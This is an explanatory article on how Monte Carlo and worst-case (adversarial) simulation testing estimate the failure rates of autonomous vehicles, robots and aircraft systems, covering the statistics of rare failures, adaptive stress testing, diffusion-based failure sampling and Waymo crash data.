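# When worst-case and Monte Carlo scenario testing agree on an autonomous system's failure rate

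## What a failure rate is and how test scenarios are chosen

Driverless cars, drones, autonomous ships and walking robots need safety testing before they work among people, and much of that testing takes place in computer simulation. A tester sets up a situation, lets the machine respond, and records whether the run ends in a failure such as a collision or a fall. In Monte Carlo testing, testers draw situations at random, according to how often they expect each one to occur in real use. In worst-case testing, also called adversarial testing, they choose situations intended to make the machine fail. Both methods produce a share of failed runs that looks like a failure rate.

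Worst-case and Monte Carlo testing generally give different failure rates, because each averages over its own mix of situations, and a mix chosen for its difficulty contains more failures. The rates can agree under certain conditions, mainly that the tester knows how likely each hard situation would be in real use and corrects for having picked it too often. Testers can also compare the regions in which the system stays safe instead of rates, but that comparison has its own conditions.

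The gap can be very wide. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the driving software of a commercial self-driving truck. In their simulated highway scene, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The researchers kept the software the same and changed how the noise was chosen. In 2,000 Monte Carlo runs, with the noise drawn at random, the truck never collided. When a learning algorithm called adaptive stress testing chose the noise to cause collisions, the truck collided in 94.6% of 300 runs. The collision rate was about 3% with a different search method, which trains a generative model to produce varied and fairly likely failures.

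### System, scenario and testing policy

The system under test is the vehicle or robot, including its software, whose safety the tester wants to measure. Testers usually treat it as a black box, which means they run it and watch what it does but either don't know its inner workings or don't use them. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) also counts systems that are too complex to reason about explicitly as black boxes, so a large neural network is a black box even to someone who has a copy of it. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) points out that a maker may conceal the internal model to protect proprietary information. In ship automation, the field that paper covers, suppliers can deliver a component as compiled code that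 hides the algorithm.

*On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) gives a much stronger definition, in which a tester with no prior knowledge must treat every possible way the system could respond as equally likely. The paper summarizes this as "a robot can do anything". Most testing needs to assume only that the tester can't learn about the system except by running it.

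A scenario is one test run, fixed by a starting state and by what the surroundings do during the run. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, write it as a list:

x = [s(0), u(0), u(1), …, u(k)]

Here s(0) holds the positions, speeds and headings of all the vehicles at the start, and each u holds the other vehicles' actions at one time step. The list omits the tested car's own actions because they are the response that the run is supposed to reveal. A scenario in which another car cuts in at constant speed needs only two numbers, the gap between the cars and their relative speed when the cut-in begins. Scenarios can also include disturbances other than traffic. A Stanford AI Lab blog post that accompanies the survey by Corso and colleagues lists sensor noise and weather among the disturbances that can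 make a system fail. In the truck study, only the noise varied.

The testing policy determines how the other road users or disturbances act during a run. It may follow a fixed sequence of actions or react to the system under test, as a human driver would. A Monte Carlo tester uses a policy that imitates ordinary behaviour, while a worst-case tester uses one that favours dangerous actions and may also choose difficult starting states. If both testers examine the same system and count the same events as failures, the two methods differ only in these choices.

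### Defining failure and its rate

Two tests count the same events only if they define failure the same way. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, score each run on a continuous scale of safety. Their main example is the run's smallest time-to-collision, the number of seconds before two vehicles would hit each other if they carried on as they were. A run counts as dangerous if its score is at or below a chosen threshold, so the rate depends on the threshold. In the truck study, Warner and colleagues counted nine collisions among 300 runs from the generative model, and another ten near misses, in which the time-to-collision dropped below 1.5 seconds without contact. Including the near misses would have about doubled the failure rate.

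O'Kelly and colleagues used a threshold on a physical quantity because they found that the question of whether the car behaved correctly had no clear answer. Suppose a car runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck coming up behind it, and nobody is hurt. Whether this was correct depends on how much the manoeuvre endangered other people and on what the rules forbid. A threshold avoids this question, but a crash caused entirely by someone else still counts against the car.

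With failure defined, the rate needs one more ingredient. The nominal distribution, written p, gives the probabilities with which testers expect scenarios to occur in real use. The failure rate, written μ, is the probability that a scenario drawn from p ends in failure. Put differently, it is the total probability that p assigns to the failing scenarios:

μ = ∫ 1[x fails] p(x) dx

The term 1[x fails] equals 1 if scenario x ends in failure and 0 otherwise. Corso and colleagues define the probability of failure in the same way, and *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022), which deals with simulated overtaking, also uses the symbol μ for the accident rate. Sometimes the same scenario can end either way, for instance because the driving software behaves with some randomness. Liu and colleagues allow for this by replacing the 0 or 1 with the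 probability of a crash given x and averaging over p as before.

By definition, μ depends on both the system and the nominal distribution p. When Warner and colleagues ran Monte Carlo tests on a different system for comparison, a simple textbook driving model, it failed in 40.1% of runs. Researchers also get p in different ways, which affects μ. O'Kelly and colleagues trained models to imitate the human drivers in public recordings of highway traffic. Warner and colleagues chose a noise distribution to represent the worst sensor performance that a safety specification would permit, without measuring a real sensor. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, studied a car braking behind another car and made all starting conditions within a certain set equally likely.

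Each of these choices gives a well-defined μ, but only the first is meant to describe ordinary traffic. Even then, O'Kelly and colleagues warn that μ is meaningful only to the extent that the distribution can be estimated from data.

### A walking robot and a sideways push

We can check all of this by hand with a small example. A robot walks at a steady pace, and in each run it receives one sideways push of strength X, positive if from the left and negative if from the right. Under the nominal distribution, X is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about two thirds of pushes lie between −1 and 1 and strong ones are rare. The robot falls if X is above 4 or below −3.5. The tester does not know these limits and can only push the robot and see what happens.

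Someone who did know them could read the failure rate from a table of the normal distribution:

μ = P(X > 4) + P(X < −3.5) = 0.0000317 + 0.0002326 ≈ 0.000264

That is about one fall in 3,800 runs. The example has two failure modes, meaning two separate regions of scenarios in which the system fails. Pushes from the right account for 88% of the failure rate, although the robot's limit on that side is only half a unit closer to zero. The difference is this large because the normal distribution's density drops so quickly in its tails.

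The unequal limits are based on experiments. In *On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling*, Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022) report trials in which a two-legged robot received a 40-newton push along its direction of travel combined with a 25-newton push from the side. The robot stayed up in all 100 trials when the sideways push came from the left, but fell in 5 out of 10 when it came from the right.

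Real robots are less predictable than the one in the example. The real one fell in only half of the trials from the right, so it doesn't have the sharp limit the example assumes. Its weak spots were also hard to guess. Under a repeated push of fixed size, it lasted at least 100 trials when stepping in place and when walking at 0.4 metres per second, but it fell in 2 trials out of 5 at 0.2 metres per second. A tester who had checked only the slower and faster gaits would have missed this. Such results lend some support to the extreme view that a black box can do anything. The example leaves out these complications so that the true μ is known and every estimate can be compared with it.

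### Three tasks that are easily confused

Corso and colleagues separate three tasks that a tester may have in mind, and Sitorus and colleagues still used the same division in November 2026. Falsification is the search for any scenario that makes the system fail. Most-likely-failure analysis is the search for the failing scenario with the highest probability under p. Failure probability estimation is the calculation of μ. For the walking robot the correct answers look like this:

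| Task | What the tester wants | Answer for the walking robot |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | any failing scenario | any push above 4 or below −3.5, for example 6 |
| Most-likely-failure analysis | the failing scenario with the highest p(x) | a push just beyond −3.5 |
| Failure probability estimation | the failure rate μ | about 0.000264 |

Finding that the robot falls at a push of 6 is useful because an engineer can then study the fall. But the nominal density at 6 is more than 100,000 times lower than at −3.5, and finding this failure does not show how often the robot would fall in use. Finding the most likely failure, at −3.5, shows where failures are concentrated, but it still does not give the failure rate μ. The density there is about 0.00087, which is not a probability and is more than three times μ. To calculate μ, the tester also has to know how much probability lies beyond −3.5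 and that there is a second failure mode on the other side.

The tasks also call for different algorithms. According to Corso and colleagues, optimisation, path planning and reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) suit the search for failures. They use importance sampling to estimate the probability of rare failures. This method deliberately draws hard scenarios, then weights each result to correct for that selection.

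Adaptive stress testing is a method for most-likely-failure analysis. In the truck study, Warner and colleagues rewarded the algorithm for causing a collision and for using probable noise to do it. The 94.6% is the success rate of that search, so it depends on how well the search works. While the researchers were tuning the algorithm, the share of collisions varied between 3% and 100% depending on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how strongly the algorithm adjusts after each round of training. Those settings don't affect how the truck drives, so a better-tuned search would raise the share of collisions without making the truck more dangerous.

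Some testers use separate tests for the two tasks. Liu and colleagues propose two examinations for driverless cars. In a competency test, the car must avoid a collision in every one of a set of chosen cases, such as cut-ins of varying difficulty. The examiners exclude cases so easy that the car hardly has to react and cases in which no car could avoid a crash. A second test estimates the crash rate in simulated natural traffic. The competency cases omit most ordinary driving, and the researchers say they do not use them to estimate a crash rate. In *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, written for a general audience, the assurance company DNV similarly warns testers who have deliberately oversampled risky scenarios not to treat the fraction of failures as the real-world rate.

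### A name for agreement

Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021) state in *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling* that a "worst-case-only" testing policy will not give the same estimate of the failure rate as Monte Carlo sampling. When different testing policies do lead to the same conclusion about a system's safety, they call it "safety characterization consensus".

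Consensus can also be about safety conclusions other than a failure rate. Weng and colleagues regard consensus on the failure rate between Monte Carlo testing and importance sampling as well established, because both approach the same μ as the number of runs grows. Many policies that test only dangerous cases never approach μ. For example, a tester who always pushes the walking robot with a strength of 5 will see it fall every time, so the result will stay at 100% no matter how many runs they add. Weng and colleagues therefore propose describing a system by the set of states in which it stays safe, and they prove that different testing policies converge on the same set if those policies make the same critical actions available.

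## How Monte Carlo testing estimates the failure rate

To estimate the failure rate, a Monte Carlo tester draws n scenarios from the nominal distribution p, runs the system in each, counts the failures and divides by n:

μ̂ = (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Zₙ) / n

Here Zᵢ is 1 if run i ends in failure and 0 otherwise. For the walking robot, three falls in 10,000 random pushes would give an estimate of 0.0003, compared with the true rate of 0.000264.

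### Why the estimate is unbiased

An estimate is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the whole test equals the true value. Each Zᵢ equals 1 with probability μ, by the definition of μ, so its expected value is μ. The average of the Zᵢ has the same expected value, so it is an unbiased estimate of μ.

This argument uses no facts about the system. The estimate is unbiased whether the robot has two failure modes or two hundred, and even if the same push makes it fall on some runs but not on others. The method is therefore well suited to black boxes. Its assumptions are about the test itself: the scenarios come from p, the system stays the same throughout, and the tester recognises every failure.

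### How large the error is

A single test can still be far from the true rate. To find out how far, start with one run. Since Z is either 0 or 1, Z² equals Z, and the variance of one run is μ − μ², or μ(1 − μ). Averaging n independent runs divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, and dividing it by μ gives the error as a share of the true rate:

relative standard error = √[(1 − μ) / (nμ)]

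When failures are rare, 1 − μ is almost 1, so the relative error is about one divided by the square root of nμ, the expected number of failures. A test that produces 100 failures has a relative error of about 10%, whether it took a thousand runs or a billion. The formula does not include the number of variables in a scenario, so a cut-in with two variables and a traffic scene with hundreds need the same number of runs if their failure rates are equal.

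Estimating the walking robot's failure rate with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 378,000 runs. In *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026) give the same relationship as a rule of thumb. At a failure rate of 10⁻ʳ, an error of 10% requires about 10ʳ⁺² runs.

Even then, roughly one test in three will miss the true rate by more than 10%. To be within 10% in 95% of tests, a tester needs about 1.45 million pushes, assuming that the estimates follow a bell curve. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) derives a sufficient number of runs without that assumption: n ≥ (1 − μ)/(μβr²), where r is the allowed relative error and β is the allowed probability of exceeding it. That comes to about 7.6 million pushes, which is more than the tester needs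 because the inequality behind it has to hold for every possible distribution.

### Intervals, and tests with no failures

The tester doesn't know μ, so a report of the result should include a range of rates that fit the count. The number of failures in n independent runs follows a binomial distribution:

P(k failures) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] μᵏ(1 − μ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

This formula gives an exact 95% interval, known as the Clopper-Pearson interval. Its lower end is the rate at which k or more failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the rate at which k or fewer would have a probability of 2.5%. For three falls in 10,000 runs, the interval goes from about 0.00006 to 0.00088, a fourteenfold range. The common shortcut of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors would give a negative lower end, which is impossible for a rate.

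Sometimes there are no failures to count. The walking robot gets through 10,000 random pushes without a single fall in about 7% of tests, and the estimate is then exactly zero. The tester can still set an upper limit. If the failure rate were ε, n runs would all be clean with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. To claim a rate below ε at confidence level 1 − β, the tester needs enough clean runs to push this probability down to β:

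n ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence takes 29,956 runs without a failure. At that confidence level, the required number of runs is always close to 3/ε, where ε is the failure-rate limit. The walking robot's true failure rate is above 1 in 10,000, so it should fail this test. Its chance of surviving all 29,956 pushes is about 1 in 2,700.

The same rule also applies when a robot that can fail happens to pass every run. After 10,000 clean runs, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the robot's failure rate is below about 0.0003. That bound is correct, although the estimate of zero is wrong. In the truck study by Warner and colleagues, 2,000 Monte Carlo runs without a collision support only the claim that the collision rate is below about 0.15%.

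### Why safer systems cost more to test

For a fixed relative error, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to 1/μ, so a safer system takes more runs to test. Suppose engineers improve the walking robot until it falls only at pushes above 5 or below −4.5, one unit further out on each side. Its failure rate drops to about 3.7 in a million. Estimating that rate with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 27 million runs, 72 times as many as before.

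Arief and colleagues prove that moderately increasing the number of runs does not keep the estimate accurate as failures become rarer. They use γ to measure how rare failure is and assume that the failure rate μ shrinks exponentially as γ grows. If the number of runs grows only polynomially in γ, for example as γ², the probability that the estimate misses μ by more than any fixed percentage below 100% approaches 1.

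Suppose a robot's failure rate is 10 to the power −γ, and a tester runs it 1,000γ² times. At γ = 3, the tester expects nine failures in 9,000 runs. At γ = 4, the expected number falls to 1.6 in 16,000 runs, and at γ = 6, to only 0.036 in 36,000 runs. Almost every test at γ = 6 therefore gives an estimate of zero. In the rare test with one failure, the estimate is 1 in 36,000, which is 28 times too high. The method is still unbiased because the zeros and the rare overestimates average out to the true rate, but the estimate from nearly every test is useless.

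How much this matters depends on how long a run takes. At one minute per push, 378,000 runs would take one computer almost nine months. But no run depends on the result of another, so 100 computers could finish them in under three days. Splitting up the runs doesn't help enough with the industrial simulations Monteiro and colleagues have in mind, in which one run can take several days of computing time.

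### Road miles as a sample

Test driving on public roads is also a form of Monte Carlo testing. Traffic supplies the scenarios, and each mile counts as a run. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how many miles a fleet would need to drive. It uses the 2013 US rates for human drivers as benchmarks and a 95% confidence level throughout.

| Event, with human rate per 100 million miles | Miles with no such event, to show the rate is no higher | Miles to estimate that rate within 20% | Miles to show a rate 20% lower (80% chance of success) |
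|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries, 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes, 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million | 65 million |

The 275 million miles come from the rule for zero failures, with ε set to the human death rate. The 8.8 billion miles come from the error formula, because an estimate within 20% at 95% confidence requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles at the time. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 400 years to cover 8.8 billion miles. They concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

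Google's project later became the robotaxi company Waymo, which has driven far more miles than a fleet of 100 cars could. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that Waymo reached 100 million autonomous miles in July 2025 and 200 million in February 2026. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026) reported in late October that the total had passed 300 million. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Waymo's cars were driving 6 million miles a week by 24 November, up from about 3.9 million in the second quarter.

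There is enough data to estimate the rate of crashes of any kind. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 reported Waymo crashes in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles. That is about 5.6 crashes per million miles, with a relative standard error of 4%. The mileage is less certain than the crash count, and the paper gives a plausible range of 100 to 130 million miles. Many of these crashes were also trivial. Waymo estimates that neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour in 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

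More serious events are rarer, so there are fewer cases to count. The numbers below are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes for its 271.3 million miles. The figures for human drivers cover the same distance on surface streets in the areas where Waymo's cars drive.

| Crash outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Relative standard error of Waymo's rate |
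|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 7% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 11% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 58% |

The rate of serious crashes is still poorly known, because a count of three leaves the same fourteenfold range as the walking robot's three falls. But even the upper end of that range, about nine crashes, is far below the 58 expected of human drivers. Testing can therefore establish a large difference from a benchmark long before it measures the rate precisely. The count of three may be slightly low, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report.

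Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to test deaths separately. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 300 million miles would produce an average of about 3.3 deaths. Waymo's total is now above the 275 million miles required by the zero-failure rule, but that rule applies only if there were no deaths, which depends on what counts as a failure. In August 2026, CBS News reported that a man in Dallas died after another car struck him, causing him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo's crash statistics include collisions regardless of fault. If one death counts, the binomial formula raises the required distance from 275 million to 435 million miles, and if two count, to 578 million.

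Waymo could soon drive far enough to show that its death rate is below the human one. Suppose its true rate were 80% lower, roughly the reduction it reports for injury crashes. Its cars would then have an 87% chance of covering 578 million miles with no more than two deaths, which would be enough to show this. At 6 million miles a week, they would go from 300 million miles to 578 million in about 11 months. Kalra and Paddock estimated much longer times because they assumed a smaller fleet and an improvement of only 20%. At the current pace, estimating the death rate to within 20% would still take about 27 years if the rate equalled the human one, and about 140 years if it were 80% lower.

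These calculations treat all the miles as a sample from one system, but Waymo pools miles from successive software releases. The result is an average over those releases, and splitting the miles by release would leave fewer crashes to estimate each rate from. The 2013 death rate is also only a rough comparison, since it covers roads and weather that Waymo's cars rarely encounter.

Other companies offer much less evidence. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety notes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that US companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Without the mileage, nobody can calculate a crash rate. Tesla announced in December 2026 that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, found it unclear whether the total included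 supervised driving. Human drivers would cause about 0.1 deaths over that distance, so a record without deaths would provide almost no evidence about the robotaxis' death rate.

### Where the failures lie

A Monte Carlo test estimates the failure rate but is slow to reveal which scenarios are dangerous. In 10,000 random pushes, the walking robot falls on average 2.3 times when pushed from the right and 0.3 times when pushed from the left. About 73% of such tests contain no falls from left pushes, so the tester would see no sign of this failure mode. Monteiro and colleagues point out more generally that a failure probability does not explain why the failure occurs.

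The failing runs give some information about how the system fails, if there are enough of them. They appear in the same proportions as failures would in use, as long as p is right. Among 378,000 pushes, the tester would see about 88 falls from the right and 12 from the left, and could estimate where each limit lies. Similarly, 88 of the roughly 183 injury crashes in Waymo's road data were front-to-rear collisions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that a comparison at 7.1 million miles gave overall reductions in crash rates, while a later one at 56.7 million miles could divide the crashes into eleven types.

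Three serious crashes are too few for such a breakdown. A simulated test of a mature system often has the same problem, because the system handles nearly all the scenarios easily. Corso and colleagues describe random search for a failing scenario as inefficient or even intractable when failures are rare. They recommend using a continuous safety score, such as the smallest distance between two vehicles, to steer the search towards more dangerous scenarios.

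## How worst-case testing searches for failures

A worst-case tester uses the result of each run to choose a more dangerous scenario for the next. Corso and colleagues treat this search as an optimisation problem. The tester defines a cost c(x) that is low when the system comes close to failing in scenario x, and looks for the scenario with the lowest cost:

x* = arg min c(x)

For the walking robot, the search could minimize the margin, meaning how many degrees further the robot could have leaned without falling. If a push of 2 leaves a smaller margin than a push of 1, the tester tries 3 next and keeps increasing the push until the robot falls. This takes a handful of runs, while random pushes cause a fall only about once in 3,800 runs.

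With a black box, the tester can't calculate which change to the scenario would lower the cost fastest, so the search can use only the results of runs. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a scenario and keeps those that lower the cost. It sometimes also keeps a change that raises the cost, which helps it move on from a scenario that every small change would make safer. Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of scenarios and combine the most dangerous ones. *Dynasto* (2026) uses an evolutionary search to choose the starting conditions of a traffic scene and reinforcement learning to control the other traffic.

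### Four aims of a search

The simplest aim is to find any failure. For the walking robot, the search might stop at a push of 4.7, but the exact number depends on the search's starting point and step size.

Other searches look for the most severe failure. They often score each run by its robustness, the margin by which it met the safety requirement. The score is negative if the run violated the requirement. If harder pushes make a robot fall worse, the search returns the largest push the tester allows. With a permitted range of −6 to 6, that is 6 or −6, and a wider range would give a larger answer for the same robot. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) criticises many tests of this kind for ignoring physical limits such as a car's maximum braking. Such tests can put the car in situations it cannot possibly handle and then unfairly reject it.

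A search can instead look for the most likely failure, which for the walking robot is a push just beyond −3.5. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, prefer this aim because some failure is almost always possible. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the lane too late for any driving software to avoid the crash. Finding the most likely failure requires the nominal distribution p, which the first two aims do not need. Testers can also combine aims, as in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), where the search favours failures that are both severe and likely.

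The fourth aim is to train a reactive opponent, a testing policy that responds to the system during the run. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024) trained one to make a four-legged robot fall. The opponent received the same sensor information as the robot's controller and could push the robot's body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a test platform where the surrounding vehicles become more aggressive when the tested car is coping well. In the push example, each run has only one push, so an opponent would have nothing to react to, and if it were rewarded only for falls, it would learn to push hard every time.

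### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing trains an opponent to cause failures but also rewards it for using probable disturbances, so that it searches for the most likely failure. The method treats the simulator as a Markov decision process, in which an agent repeatedly observes the current state, chooses an action and receives a reward. The next state depends only on the current state and the action. The opponent is the agent. It controls the surroundings, and the system under test is part of the world it acts on, whereas in ordinary robot training the robot is the agent.

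A run goes as follows:

1. The simulator starts from a fixed initial state.
2. At each time step, the agent chooses a disturbance, such as a pedestrian's acceleration or an error in a sensor reading.
3. The system under test responds, and the simulator moves forward one step.
4. The simulator reports how probable the disturbance was and whether a failure has occurred.
5. The run ends at a failure or at a time limit, and the agent uses its total reward to adjust its later choices.

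In the version by Lee and colleagues, the total reward is:

- Σ log p(u(t) | s(t)) + R, if the run ends in failure
- Σ log p(u(t) | s(t)) − d, if it does not

Here u(t) is the disturbance at step t, s(t) is the state, R is a bonus for failure, and d measures how far the run was from failing. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the sum ranks whole sequences of disturbances by how likely they are. The term d helps early in training, before the agent has caused any failures, by showing which attempts came closest.

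In the walking robot example, suppose the agent gets no bonus for a fall but loses 1,000 points if the robot stays up, leaving closeness aside. A push of 6 scores −18.9, the logarithm of its nominal density. A push just above 4 scores −8.9, and one just beyond −3.5 scores −7.0, the best possible result. With no push, the score is −1,000.9. If the penalty were only 5 points, not pushing would score −5.9, higher than any fall, so the agent would learn not to push.

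Even with a large penalty, the agent can miss the most probable failure. An agent that begins with pushes from the left can settle just above 4, because a slightly weaker push loses 1,000 points and a stronger one is less probable. To find the failure at −3.5, it would have to try hard pushes from the other side. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, warn that the method is prone to such local solutions and needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario.

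Researchers have used two main kinds of algorithm to train the agent. Monte Carlo tree search, which despite its name is not a form of Monte Carlo testing, builds a tree of disturbance sequences. It uses most of its runs on branches that have given high rewards, but adds a bonus for branches it has rarely tried. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose a disturbance from the current state.

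Lee and colleagues used tree search on prototypes of ACAS X, which advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The search had no access to the software's internal state, so it controlled only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. Replaying the same seeds returned the simulator to the same situation. In encounters between three aircraft, the search found near collisions from 25 of 100 starting situations. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, tree search found more near collisions as its computing time increased, while Monte Carlo sampling found none in the same time.

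The researchers also searched for encounters that only one of two systems, ACAS X or its predecessor TCAS, would handle safely. From 2,700 starting situations, they found 10 that could lead to a near collision only with ACAS X and 22 that could lead to one only with TCAS. Monte Carlo studies had also found ACAS X to be safer. Worst-case and Monte Carlo testing can therefore agree on which of two systems is safer without agreeing on either one's failure rate.

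### An early test at a pedestrian crossing

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) extended the method from aircraft to cars in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*. In their simulation, a car approached a crossing at about 25 miles per hour, controlled by a simple driving model that ignored anyone not yet in the road. The agent controlled the pedestrians' accelerations and the errors in the car's measurements of their positions and speeds. If a run ended without a collision, the agent lost 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian at the end.

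Both algorithms found collisions in all three versions of the scene, but deep reinforcement learning found more probable ones. In the first version, it used about 800,000 simulator steps, while a single tree search averaged about 4.9 million. The researchers multiplied that average by 100, giving 491 million, because they wanted enough repetitions to trust the result. In the second version, a single tree search took only about 18,500 steps. Tree search also had trouble removing unnecessary sensor noise because each seed set the noise and the pedestrians' movements together.

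The second version exposed a flaw in the driving model. The pedestrian started further from the road and only had to keep walking normally for a collision to occur. The car ignored them until they stepped into the road, which left it little time to react. In the other two versions, a pedestrian turned towards the car, and the researchers blamed the pedestrian. They had defined failure as any collision, so the search did not favour collisions that the car could have avoided.

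### Sampling the whole range of failures

Adaptive stress testing tends to find one failure, or many similar ones. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, instead try to generate failures in the proportions in which they would occur in use. The distribution they aim for is:

p*(x) = 1[x fails] p(x) / μ

For the walking robot, 88% of samples from this distribution would be pushes from the right and 12% would be pushes from the left. Most would be only slightly beyond the robot's limits. A tester with these samples would know about both failure modes but still not know μ.

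The method uses a diffusion model, a type of neural network best known for generating images. Training adds random noise to examples and teaches the network to remove it. The trained network can then turn pure noise into new examples, which here are sequences of disturbances. Failures are too rare to provide enough training examples at the start, so the algorithm approaches them in stages:

1. It draws disturbances from p, runs the simulator and scores how close each run came to failure.
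2. It trains the model on these runs, so that the model can generate disturbances for a requested score.
3. It asks the model for scores between the current threshold and actual failure, and runs the results.
4. It lowers the threshold to keep only the most dangerous share of the new runs, often half, and retrains the model on every run so far that met the previous threshold.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the threshold reaches failure.

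The retraining step selects runs by their score without weighting them by p, so it does not guarantee the right proportions. Delecki and colleagues therefore compared the results with real failures from very large Monte Carlo tests. They measured coverage, the share of real failures with at least one generated sample nearby. In a simulated lunar landing with a failure rate of 5.6 in 10 million, collecting the real failures took 2 billion runs, or 520 days on one processor core. The diffusion method used 100,000 runs. After training, 67% of its samples were failures, and they covered 88% of the real ones. Adaptive stress testing produced failures in 91% of its samples but covered only 3% of the real ones.

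Coverage was less consistent in a follow-up study by Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*. They simulated a car with noisy sensors crossing a junction while a second car arrived from one of four directions. They ran more than 770 million Monte Carlo simulations over three weeks to see what the real failures looked like.

| Second car arrives from | Failures per million Monte Carlo runs | Failures among the model's samples | Coverage of real failures |
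|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.45 | 21.3% | 80% |
| West | 21.7 | 0.9% | 43% |
| East | 92.5 | 1.6% | 78% |
| North | 757 | 0.5% | 90% |

Research papers often call the third column a "failure rate", as *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) notes. The column measures how efficiently the model produces failures, and it was highest for the direction with the fewest real failures. For cars from the west, coverage was 43%, so the samples missed more than half of the real failures. The researchers knew this only because they had already run 50 million Monte Carlo simulations for that direction.

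### Testing a commercial truck

These experiments mostly used simple or academic control software. In July 2026, Warner and colleagues reported the first use of both methods on a commercial driving planner, the truck software described earlier. In the cut-in scene, the error in the other vehicle's perceived position was normally distributed, changed at every time step and grew with the distance to that vehicle. Along the road, its standard deviation was 1 metre plus 2% of that distance.

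| | Monte Carlo | Adaptive stress testing | Diffusion-based sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | none | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Collisions in training | – | 87.7% | 2.4% |
| Test runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Collisions in test runs | 0 | 94.6% | 3% |
| Total running time | 26.2 hours | 14.5 hours | 16.8 hours |

Monte Carlo testing had more runs and more time than either search, even counting their training, and still found no collisions. But the table leaves out the 4,500 runs used to tune adaptive stress testing, 300 for each of 15 combinations of settings. A tester with a new system might have to repeat some of that work.

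Adaptive stress testing is designed to find the most likely failures, but it did not find them. Its test runs had an average log-probability of −2,870, compared with −1,491 for diffusion-based sampling, and Warner and colleagues report that the diffusion method consistently found the more probable collisions. This was partly because the stress-testing agent added unnecessary noise, first shifting the other vehicle's apparent position to the right when causing a collision required an error to the left. Such a result is a poor starting point for methods that estimate μ from the most likely failure.

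The collisions were still useful for diagnosis. The researchers grouped the noise sequences from 300 collisions into three patterns, and replaying these patterns caused collisions in every scenario they tried. In these patterns, errors along the road mattered more than sideways errors. Of the nine collisions from diffusion-based sampling, they judged four unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than it could, and they attributed the other five to the planner.

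### When a search finds no failures

A search can also end without finding any failures. The Stanford AI Lab blog post lists as an open question how sure a tester can then be that the system is safe. *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) points out that ordinary search methods give no guarantee when the testing budget runs out. The limit of about 3/n after n clean Monte Carlo runs does not apply either, because it requires scenarios drawn at random from p. Suppose a search tries 10,000 pushes on the walking robot, all between 0 and 3.9, and the robot survives every one. The tester has still learned nothing about pushes from the right, which account for most of the robot's failure rate.

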